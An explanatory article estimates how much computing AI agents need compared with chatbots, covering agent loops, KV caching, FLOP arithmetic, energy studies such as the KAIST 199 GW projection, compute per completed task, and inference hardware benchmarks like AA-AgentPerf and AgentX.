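# How much computing advanced AI agents will need, and whether that justifies building more hardware

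## What does it mean for an AI agent to need computing power?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it plans, uses software tools, reads what they return and repeats until it finishes a task. A chatbot usually answers in one go, so an agent does more computing per request, often much more. Chip makers, AI companies and some forecasters argue that if agents need far more computing than chatbots, and people are going to use agents widely, the world should build far more hardware. In February 2026, analysts asked whether the big cloud companies could sustain capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, pointed to the usefulness of agents and said "you're seeing incredible compute demand because of it" (Fortune, 2026). His public statements have put the growth in computing needs at anything from a hundredfold to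 a millionfold.

In AI, "compute" means computing work or capacity, which people measure in operations, chips, power or money. Whether agents need a lot of it depends on what the hardware does while an agent works, and on which of several quantities "need" refers to.

### One bug fix, step by step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. The model consists largely of parameters, numbers its developers adjust during training. To predict the next token, it makes a forward pass, a long series of multiplications and additions that combine the text so far with those parameters. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and an agent does it continually as it works.

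*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows one agent through a repair to astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent consisted of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenHands, a program that carries out the model's requests to use tools. The repair took 31 rounds. The model planned in round 1, and by round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug. It wrote another script for debugging in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarized the fix in round 31.

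Each round is a fresh call to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that displays a file. The program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The text the model takes into account on a call is its context, which in an agent keeps growing until the task ends or the program replaces the history with a shorter version.

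Resending the whole conversation on every call adds up quickly. Suppose each round of a 31-round task adds 2,000 tokens. The finished conversation is 62,000 tokens long, but the model receives 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 992,000. In general, if each of *n* rounds adds *k* tokens, the model receives *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total.

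The model does not have to reprocess all that text on every call. It handles a call in two stages. In prefill, it processes the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, in the KV cache. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, using attention to draw on the stored results and adding each new token's keys and values to the cache. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the cache and prefill only what is new. Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one for this reason, and Bolin notes that the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. In the invented example, reusing the cache reduces prefill from 992,000 tokens to 62,000.

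Re-reading cached text still takes computing power, because the model has to read the whole cache for each new token. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) logged ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A typical request contained 804 new input tokens, 153,355 cached ones and 389 tokens of output. They estimated that reading the cached tokens took 3.7 watt-hours of chip energy, and that processing them afresh would have added another 9.3. Both figures come from a formula that its developers had checked only on much shorter contexts, so the exact ratio is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that cached text takes some energy to process, but less than new text.

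### Two operations per parameter

Engineers count a model's arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on numbers with a decimal point. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The estimate uses active rather than total parameters because many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network.

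Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6 as its test case, an open model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Take a request in which such a model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000:

2 × 32 billion = 64 billion FLOP per token

64 billion × 9,000 tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That is 580 trillion operations. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips can nominally do about 10,000 trillion per second, so at full speed it would finish the arithmetic for the whole exchange in about 0.06 seconds.

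The sum leaves out attention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of the rule, gives the fuller version, in which *N* is the number of parameters:

FLOP per token ≈ 2*N* + 2 × layers × context length × width

Width here means how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. For a model of the standard shape in that paper, the attention term equals the parameter term when the context is twelve times the width. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, could reasonably leave out attention because it typically made up less than a tenth of the total for the models it covered. Attention matters more for agents. With a width of 10,000, it equals the parameter term at 120,000 tokens, and the typical Claude Code request above was longer than that. Newer designs change the constants, but the 2-FLOP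 rule gives only a minimum for agents, and the real figure can be much higher.

Training follows each forward pass with a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that the backward pass takes twice as much computation because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass. One finds the change in the parameters, and the other passes the error on to earlier layers. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

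### Three requirements under one word

People who say that agents "need" more compute may mean compute to train a capable agent, to run one agent on one task, or to run as many agents as people want. People in the debate often conflate the three, but evidence about one can be of very little use in estimating the others.

Training takes a large amount of computing, but a developer does it only once per model. If our 32-billion-parameter model learned from 10 trillion tokens, a round number for illustration, training would take 6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 3.3 billion of the requests above. This figure omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on tasks and developers reward its successes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study notes, includes that stage as a separate term in the total, alongside pretraining and inference.

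A single task takes little compute compared with training, even for an agent. Running agents takes a lot of compute only when they do many tasks. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so a model of any size uses more compute for running than for training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. (This ignores attention and counts only tokens that the model processes afresh.) A popular model may pass this point, which a model with few users never reaches.

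Developers can also trade computing used in training against computing used to run the model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a smaller model can match a larger one if it is trained on more data. This takes more computing than the most efficient way to train a model of that ability, but the smaller model then needs less for every token it processes. An increase in training compute may therefore reflect a developer's choice to reduce the computing needed per task.

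An estimate of the computing needed to train a human-level agent could justify a big cluster for the length of the training run, but it doesn't show how many data centres anyone needs afterwards. Measuring how many tokens an agent uses to fix a bug doesn't show how many bug fixes people will pay for. The case for a very large build-out rests mostly on the third requirement, which depends on customers as much as on computer science.

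### From operations to chips

One identity connects these quantities for agents in use:

**hardware needed = tasks per second × tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved)**

Handling a million of the 9,000-token requests every second takes 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model of inference with real test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their stated speed on the arithmetic itself. At that speed, handling the requests would require about 89,000 GB200 chips.

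That answer is too low. *How much AI inference can we do* warns against this kind of division because, in practice, memory limits inference more than arithmetic does. During decode, the chip spends much of its time waiting for parameters and cached results to arrive. Once Epoch AI allows for memory, attention and other delays, a rack of 72 chips serves about 400 of these requests per second, so a million requests per second take about 180,000 chips. In the identity, this means the share of speed achieved is about 32%. Longer inputs require disproportionately more chips. When the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, each request contains 14 times as many tokens, but the same chips complete only a fortieth as many requests.

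Agents most obviously raise the number of tokens per task, because they work in many rounds and reprocess earlier context as they go. Long contexts also raise the FLOP per token, because attention requires more computation, and tend to lower the share of peak speed that the hardware achieves. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a hardware benchmark built from recorded coding sessions in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Agents may also raise the number of tasks per second, if people give them work they would never have typed into a chatbot.

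Using the identity requires care about which tokens to count. In the typical Claude Code request, only 1,193 of 154,548 tokens were new input or output and so went through the full forward pass. Multiplying the whole count by 2 FLOP per parameter overstates the arithmetic done with the model's parameters about 130-fold, but ignoring the cached tokens leaves out the attention and memory traffic they cause. Headlines about token volumes seldom include the number of cached tokens.

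Better methods can reduce the hardware needed by changing the same terms. *FlowPlan* (2026) is one of many attempts to cut tokens per task, using more careful planning and checking. Mixtures of experts and smaller models of equal ability cut FLOP per token. Serving software can raise the share of peak speed achieved on chips that a company already owns. Quilici and colleagues report that stopping a serving program from recompiling its code for every new context length raised output by 27%. Changing the order in which chips do prefill and decode raised output by 141%, but it also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The hardware needed therefore depends partly on how long users are willing to wait.

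These terms also affect each other. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 7%. The agent used extra rounds to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Relative to what?

A compute requirement has no fixed value. It holds for a given level of ability, a given method and a given date.

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software repairs. All eight solved 230 of them and all eight failed on 100. For those 100, the experiment shows how much compute the models used, but not how much the repairs needed. The models generally used more compute on them than on the 230 that every model solved. An agent that cannot do a job may keep re-reading files and retrying. Token counts from real use include that waste, so they can be much higher than what the job needs. They can also be lower,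 because a weak model may never reach the answer however long it runs.

The way an agent works affects how much computing it uses, even on tasks that every model completes. Across the 500 repairs, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 repairs that all of them solved. The program around the model also matters. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of one finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs, with the same model and the same standard of review.

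The number of chips needed also depends on when the work is done. Nvidia's GB300 racks have one and a half times the stated speed of the GB200 racks in the example, so going by stated speed alone, the same work would take a third fewer chips. Epoch AI also expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best. A forecast that multiplies today's tokens per task by the number of tasks in 2030 therefore gives the computing power needed to do future work with 2026 agents on 2026 chips. That figure is too high if the work stays the same and the methods improve, but it may be too low if people use better agents for much longer jobs.

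## How much more computing does an agent use than a chatbot?

In published comparisons, an agent typically uses from about 2 to 3,500 times as much computing as an ordinary chat or a single answer, though on one kind of task it used only a twenty-fifth as much. The figures vary because researchers counted different things (electricity in some studies, tokens in others), gave their agents different work and compared them with different baselines. Measurement error explains little of the variation. A ratio of about 136, which leads to a forecast of 199 gigawatts of electricity demand, comes from an experiment that compared a kind of agent that uses a great deal of computing with one chat reply.

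### Twelve minutes for one question

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran that experiment in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*. They compared five designs that organize calls to the same model in different ways. In chain-of-thought, the simplest, the model reasons step by step in a single call and uses no tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. Reflexion does the same but also reviews its earlier attempts and changes its approach. LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, tries out several next steps at each point before choosing among them. LLMCompiler plans many tool calls in advance so that some can run at the same time.

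The agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles (the HotpotQA benchmark), shopped on a mock website, solved mathematics problems and wrote short programs. Not every design suited every task. The agents used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters running on a single Nvidia A100 chip and one with 70 billion running on eight. Chain-of-thought called the model once per request, while the designs with tools averaged 9.2 calls and LATS alone averaged 71.

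For the energy comparison, Kim and colleagues used Reflexion and LATS at the settings that gave the most correct answers on HotpotQA. Their baseline used one model call for each reply in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model and design | Correct answers | Time | Energy per query | Relative to chat | Power at 13.7 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chat reply | no score | 4.2 s | 0.32 Wh | 1 | 0.2 GW |
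| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.53 Wh | 130.9 | 23.7 GW |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.76 Wh | 71.7 | 13.0 GW |
| 70B, chat reply | no score | 6.4 s | 2.55 Wh | 1 | 1.5 GW |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.41 Wh | 136.5 | 198.9 GW |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.48 Wh | 62.1 | 90.5 GW |

The energy ratios largely follow the running times. With the larger model, Reflexion took 113 times as long as a chat reply on the same eight chips and used 136.5 times the energy. The group ran one request at a time, so the chips sat idle while an agent waited for Wikipedia. In tests with the smaller model, chips were idle for up to 54.5% of the running time on tasks with slow tools.

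Chat conversations have no correct answer to score, so the comparison can't show how much the extra energy improved accuracy. It does show that using more energy doesn't always give higher accuracy. LATS on the small model got 80% of the questions right, while Reflexion on the large one got 67% and used 15 times the energy. The choice of the most accurate settings also matters, because the last few points of accuracy take by far the most work. Reflexion gained 4% in accuracy from 8.7 more seconds of work at a low setting, but the same gain from a higher starting point took another 269.5 seconds.

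In the same study, Kim and colleagues found a much smaller ratio when they measured how many requests a server could handle from many users at once. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the server could sustain 6.4 chat requests per second, compared with 2.6 HotpotQA questions or 1.2 shopping tasks for the ReAct agent. By that measure, an agent needs 2.5 to 5.3 times as much hardware as a chatbot. The results don't conflict, because ReAct is a simpler design than Reflexion or LATS. But commercial providers serve many users at once, so the smaller ratio is a better guide to how much data-centre hardware a simple agent needs.

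### From one query to 199 gigawatts

Kim and colleagues went on to ask how much power agents would draw if people used them as often as they use Google, which handles about 13.7 billion searches a day:

348.41 Wh × 13.7 billion ≈ 4.77 × 10¹² Wh per day

4.77 × 10¹² Wh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 199 GW

The paper's figure for the average load on the whole US grid is 477 GW. Its arithmetic for the agents' power demand is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The calculation assumes that every web search becomes a twelve-minute agent run. It uses the row of the table with the highest energy use, although LATS on the small model answered more questions correctly and would need 13 GW. It also assumes that each query has eight chips to itself, although batching (processing several users' requests together) would spread the energy over many queries. The energy figure comes from a sample of 50 questions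 of one kind.

The hardware, agent methods and model were also old. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, Reflexion and LATS date from 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. None is close to what a provider would choose for a new agent service in late 2026.

Kim and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it leaves out cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and because leading models have far more than 70 billion parameters. The omitted equipment would add to the total, but the argument about size is weaker. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, has fewer than half as many active parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

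The paper also includes a more modest case. Dividing ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time by seven gives 71.4 million people a day, and one Reflexion query from each would take about 1 GW, the output of a large power station. That would still matter if it held for current agents. The 199 GW figure would need nearly all of its inputs replaced before it could be used in a forecast.

### Four times or a thousand times

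Anthropic published much lower ratios in June 2025. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and teams of agents about 15 times as many. These figures come from real use, but Anthropic did not explain what it considered a typical chat or how it counted text that the model read more than once.

Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) found a similar number by measuring electricity use. For *Energy per Successful Goal*, they gave the same questions to an agent and to a model that answered in one call. They divided the total energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of questions answered correctly. In the original version of the paper, the agent used 888.1 joules per correct answer and the single call used 205.3, a ratio of 4.33. The experiments ran TinyLlama, a model with only 1 billion parameters, on a laptop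 processor, and a larger model on a remote server whose energy use the researchers could not measure.

A revised version adds results for better hardware and models of up to 30 billion parameters, and reports a wide range of ratios instead of a single one. In the 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded at least ten times, the agent always used more energy per success, from 1.84 to 51.21 times as much. On one school mathematics problem that both methods answered correctly, the single call wrote 130 tokens and used 142 joules. The agent wrote a plan, solved the problem twice and then composed a final answer, which took 778 tokens and 853 joules in total.

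The agent used less energy than the model alone when the model could hardly do the task. Panigrahy and Tyagi asked for one exact calculation, which Mistral 7B got right in 3 of 30 tries without help. An agent that passed the problem to a calculator used 4% as much energy per correct answer.

Token counts for coding agents are at the other extreme. Bai and colleagues, whose software repairs the previous section described, found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem. The agent searches a large body of code, edits it and runs tests, whereas the chat only discusses a problem. Such a ratio applies only when people move from asking for advice to handing over the work.

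Even for a single piece of work, the ratio depends on whether one measures energy per session, per user message or per call to the model. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, analysed logs of Claude Code from his own programming work. The median session used 592,439 tokens and an estimated 41 Wh, 138 times the 0.3 Wh of a typical chatbot query. This is almost exactly the KAIST ratio, but by coincidence. The session contained five messages from the user and 19 automatic replies from tools, so it used about 28 times the energy of a typical query for each user message and about 6 times for each call to the model.

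The 41 Wh estimate is also very uncertain. Couch started from outside estimates for an older model, used Anthropic's prices to guess how much energy each type of token takes, and called the result napkin math. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* puts another user's median session at about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much. That figure ranges from 250 to 1,200 Wh, depending on the energy assumed for reading cached text.

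Agent design accounts for more of the variation in computing use. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes launched 50 subordinate agents for a simple question. Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Should Agents Live?* that, on a benchmark of telecom network faults, teams of agents used up to 23.9 times the energy of one agent with the model Qwen2.5-7B, and up to 4 times with the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The teams did not consistently fix more faults than a single agent.

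The same agent can also use very different amounts of computing on the same task. When Bai and colleagues ran each repair four times, the largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. They also asked the agents to predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use.

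### Fifty turns

Much of the gap between ratios of 4 and 1,200 comes from counting the same text repeatedly. If the earlier example, in which each round added 2,000 tokens, ran for 50 rounds instead of 31, the model would receive 2,000 × 50 × 51 ÷ 2 = 2.55 million input tokens. With a perfect cache, it would process each of the conversation's 100,000 tokens only once, and the arithmetic done with its parameters would fall 25.5-fold. If the agents in the coding study reused text this well, a ratio of 1,200 in tokens received would shrink to roughly 50 in tokens newly processed, or somewhat more if the chats reused text too.

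The cache saves less on attention, because each new token must still be compared with the stored text. If we count one operation for each pair of tokens, a 100,000-token conversation takes about 100,000² ÷ 2, or 5 billion operations, with the cache. Reprocessing the conversation from the start on each of its 50 turns would take about 86 billion, or 17 times as many. Even with the cache, attention grows with the square of the conversation's length, so an agent that works for 100 turns instead of 50 processes twice as many new tokens but does four times as much attention work.

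Fortuna and colleagues' energy formula shows why this matters more on a busy server. When a chip generates replies for many users at once, it reads the model's parameters once for all of them, which divides the energy for that step among them. But it has to read each conversation's stored context separately. Adding users therefore lowers the energy per token only to a floor, and a longer context raises that floor.

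Using more tokens may not mean a higher bill, because text read from a cache is cheaper than new input. In January 2026, according to Couch, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, with text written to the cache costing 25% more and text read from it costing 90% less. At those rates, the input for the 50-turn job costs $12.75 without a cache and $1.85 with one. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compared seven agents on three kinds of work. OpenHands used the most tokens on all three but, because of caching, was not the most expensive.

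No real cache is perfect. In *KAIROS*, Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati (2026) ran coding agents that averaged 37 turns per job, with one job lasting 2,518 turns. When the agents' contexts together no longer fit in the chip's memory, the server discarded stored results and had to recompute them. The amount of computing a busy provider does then falls somewhere between the two extremes of the example.

### Where the "orders of magnitude" come from

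Several papers state that agents use orders of magnitude more energy than chatbots, but much of this repeats the KAIST result rather than independently confirming it. Yuan and colleagues give the gap as two to three orders of magnitude, a figure they take from an earlier study whose findings, as they describe them, match those of Kim and colleagues. The upper end of that range is also exaggerated, since the energy ratios in the KAIST table run from 62 to 137, which is about two orders of magnitude.

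*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) presents its figure of "one to several orders of magnitude" as an estimate, not a measurement. The calculation multiplies the energy of one model call by the number of calls and adds an allowance for tools, which assumes that every call uses the same energy. In the 50-turn example, the last call has 50 times as much context as the first, but caching removes most of the work of processing it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

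Papers also repeat token ratios from earlier sources. Fortuna and colleagues repeat Anthropic's published ratios of 4 and 15. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeats the thousandfold ratio from Bai and colleagues. Its experiments do not test that ratio, but they support two other findings from Bai and colleagues, that input makes up most of the tokens and that token use varies widely between runs.

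The independent evidence is limited to a handful of experiments, one company's summary of its own traffic and a few programmers' logs. It suggests that an agent uses roughly 2 to 50 times as much energy as a single call that could have done the same work, and more with elaborate designs like those in the KAIST study. The increase over a chat is probably larger for long coding jobs, but the energy estimates are too rough to show how much larger.

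### Compute per completed task

Dividing by chat replies makes little sense when a chatbot can't do the job at all. A more useful measure is

**compute per completed task = compute used in all attempts, including failures ÷ number of tasks completed**

If an attempt uses an amount *C* of energy and succeeds with probability *p*, repeating it until it works uses *C* ÷ *p* on average. For the KAIST table, this gives 520 Wh per correct answer for Reflexion on the large model, 193 Wh for LATS on the large model and 28 Wh for LATS on the small one. The highest figure is 18 times the lowest, compared with 15 times for a single attempt.

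Failed attempts can account for a large part of an agent's computing. In one run that Panigrahy and Tyagi traced, the agent used 2,256 joules on an attempt that failed and 1,358 on the retry that worked. Measuring only the successful attempt would have missed 62% of the energy. In Bai and colleagues' study of software repairs, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the tasks that every model failed than on those that every model solved. For GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million, so the computing used on failed tasks depends partly on how soon a model stops.

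Energy per success also gives a simple test of whether an agent is worth using. Panigrahy and Tyagi show that an agent that takes six times the energy of a single call can use less energy per success only if the single call succeeds less than one time in six, because even an agent that never fails uses six calls' worth of energy for each success. Their own agent retried only after technical errors and never checked its answers. An agent that tests its work might succeed more often, but its success rate would have to increase by a larger factor than its energy use.

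Reliability matters more on longer tasks. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares a model that gets each step right 95% of the time with one that manages 99%. Over 20 steps, the chance of getting everything right is 36% for the less reliable model and 82% for the other. If the less reliable model uses a tenth of the energy per call, it uses about a quarter as much energy per completed task at 20 steps, but more than the other model at 60 steps. The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for agents that can notice and correct their errors.

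Newer agents still fail often, which raises the compute used per completed task. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tested coding agents on 119 engineering tasks from scientific software. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, completed the most, 47.9%, with a moderate number of tokens. At that success rate, the compute per completed task is about twice the compute per attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read more tokens and completed fewer tasks.

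Comparing agents with a person is harder. Couch typically ran two or three coding agents at once for a few hours a day, which cost $15 to $20 a day at list prices. Spread over eight hours, $20 is $2.50 an hour, far less than a software engineer earns. But Couch still had to choose the tasks and direct the agents, so this cost came on top of a salary. To judge whether the agents were cheap, we would need to know how much more work Couch got done with them.

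The comparison with people looks worse for agents when measured in energy. Fortuna and colleagues put the brain's power at about 20 watts, or 160 Wh over an eight-hour day. Couch estimates that a day of coding with agents uses 1,300 Wh. A single query to Reflexion on the large Llama model used as much energy as a brain does in 17 hours. These figures understate the energy a person needs to work, because they leave out the rest of the body, the office and the computer.

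Forecasters also cannot simply convert hours of human work into tokens. The software repairs in Bai and colleagues' study came with experts' estimates of how long each would take a developer. Repairs with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the relationship was weak. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour, and 11% of those rated at over an hour used fewer than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes.

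## What kind of hardware do agents need?

An exact count of an agent's operations would not be enough to choose chips for it, because a chip's FLOP/s rating is its maximum arithmetic speed, and real work falls well short of that. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, well-optimized workloads typically reach 35–50% of the maximum, and others as little as 10–20%. Part of the shortfall comes from the wait for memory described earlier, which grows with longer contexts. Agents therefore mostly need memory that is large enough to hold their earlier context and fast enough to read it back for every new token.

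### Inside a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI's model of inference, the source of the earlier chip counts, shows which parts of inference take the most time. It describes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6 to many users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack can nominally do 720,000 trillion operations per second. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, holds 13.4 terabytes and can deliver 576 terabytes per second. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes of this memory.

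Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI counts only whichever takes longer:

**time = the larger of calculation time and data-movement time**

In prefill, when the chips process the input, calculation takes about 1 millisecond per request. Moving the data takes about 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, because the chips read the parameters once per batch. With two or more requests in the batch, calculation takes longer than moving the data, so faster memory would not help.

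During decode, when the chips generate the answer, they read all the parameters again for each new token. Over 1,000 tokens this takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Reading the KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic for one user's whole answer also takes about 0.5 milliseconds, so a rack with a single user would spend nearly all its time moving data.

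Serving many users together spreads the cost of reading the parameters. The rack can also start on the next batch's prefill while decode waits for memory, a technique called chunked prefill. If *B* is the number of users in a batch, this gives:

**time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds**

With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, a batch takes 1,304 milliseconds and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second. At that point, calculation and data movement take equally long. Adding more users then lengthens each batch in proportion to the extra output, so tokens per second stop rising and everyone waits longer.

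Measurements show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929, or 32 per user, and a tenth of the users waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

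Longer contexts reduce the number of users who can usefully be batched together. At 25,000 input tokens, computation becomes the bottleneck at 130 users instead of 869, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length while the cache grows linearly.

Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. This roughly triples decoding speed and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the bottleneck.

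The 65% of stated calculation speed mentioned earlier comes from fitting this model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The fit also put the chips at only 30% of their stated memory bandwidth and added 5 milliseconds of delay per token. These corrections cut the rack's estimated output from over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% probably understates the memory's own performance, because it also reflects the time chips spend sending data to each other. The rack figure is an extrapolation, since even the largest Kimi test used much less hardware than a full rack.

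### From 20 billion tokens to 500 million

Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing speed. If all of them served Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second or more for each user, Epoch AI estimates that they could write this much:

| Input per request | Output per request | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens |
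| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens |

Attention causes most of the fortyfold fall in total output between the first row and the last. At 8,000 tokens, prefill takes about 1 millisecond, of which arithmetic with the parameters takes about 0.7 and attention 0.3. With 16 times the input, the parameter work rises 16 times to about 11 milliseconds, while the attention work grows with the square of the input length, so it rises 256 times to about 75 milliseconds. These figures are rough because the 1 millisecond is rounded. Total output falls less steeply than prefill slows down, because a short request also spends much of its time in decode, which a longer input slows by less.

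The last row represents agents poorly, though, because the model treats every request as a single turn with nothing cached. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context has usually built it up over many rounds, so a good cache avoids most of the 86 milliseconds of prefill.

A rough correction using Epoch AI's own figures gives about 1.8 billion tokens per second instead of 500 million. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 280 megabytes, so the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it for every token they generate. All the racks together have about 27.6 million terabytes per second of bandwidth. At 30% efficiency, they could read 4.5 gigabytes about 1.8 billion times per second. Speculative decoding could raise the token rate further.

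When the cache is working, memory is the bottleneck and the arithmetic units are partly idle. This fits Epoch AI's description of long coding requests as "more deeply memory-bound", which does not follow from its single-turn calculation.

Model designers can also trade memory traffic for arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which saves a great deal of memory traffic but takes three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode. Designers accept the extra arithmetic because decode leaves arithmetic capacity idle.

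### What agents send to a server

Agents differ from the single requests in this model in several ways that affect hardware. Their inputs are longer, though mostly cached. Quilici and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis ran tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one in a hundred had over 675,000 input tokens.

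Many sessions also start sub-agents, which are short-lived helpers with a fresh context. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 44% of the sessions in SemiAnalysis's first dataset used them. Sub-agents come in bursts, and the server has no cached text for the new part of their work, so it suddenly has a lot of prefill to do. Their caches may also push the main agent's cache out of memory.

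While an agent waits for a test or a file search to finish, the chip can serve another user, but the server must either store the agent's cache or recompute it later. A system for agents therefore needs room to store the caches of many waiting agents, and a FLOP/s figure doesn't measure this capacity.

### What the agent benchmarks found

Two benchmarks replay recorded agent sessions on real hardware. One is AA-AgentPerf, which uses sessions of up to 200 turns in which agents worked on problems in public code repositories. *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis in June 2026, explains that the test keeps adding agents until the system misses a service target. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets ranged from 20 tokens per second with a first token within ten seconds to 180 tokens per second with a first token within three. The main result was the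 number of agents served per megawatt.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, served far more agents than the older Hopper generation of H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia says the GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the strictest target. Some of that gap may come from tuning. Nvidia prepared the software settings for its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X and warned that these two systems might have more room to improve. The power figures cover only the AI chips and their memory, not ordinary processors, networking or cooling.

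Artificial Analysis has since replaced the count of agents with a curve that plots total tokens per second against the speed each agent gets. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts input read from the cache in that total, so the total measures traffic handled and is a poor guide to how much arithmetic the hardware does.

SemiAnalysis's AgentX tests whether a whole system can keep track of its caches. It replays the requests from 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens, on their original schedule and at increasing numbers of simultaneous sessions. Quilici and colleagues found that when a server with eight B300 chips ran 384 sessions at once, 91% of its input was already in HBM. On a B200 server running 196 sessions, only 73% was, and almost 20% came from slower memory attached to the server's CPUs. The B300 server had room in HBM for about 43 million tokens of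 cached context, and the B200 server for 22 million. The B300 server has only 50% more HBM, but roughly twice the room for caches, because the model's parameters take up the same space on both servers.

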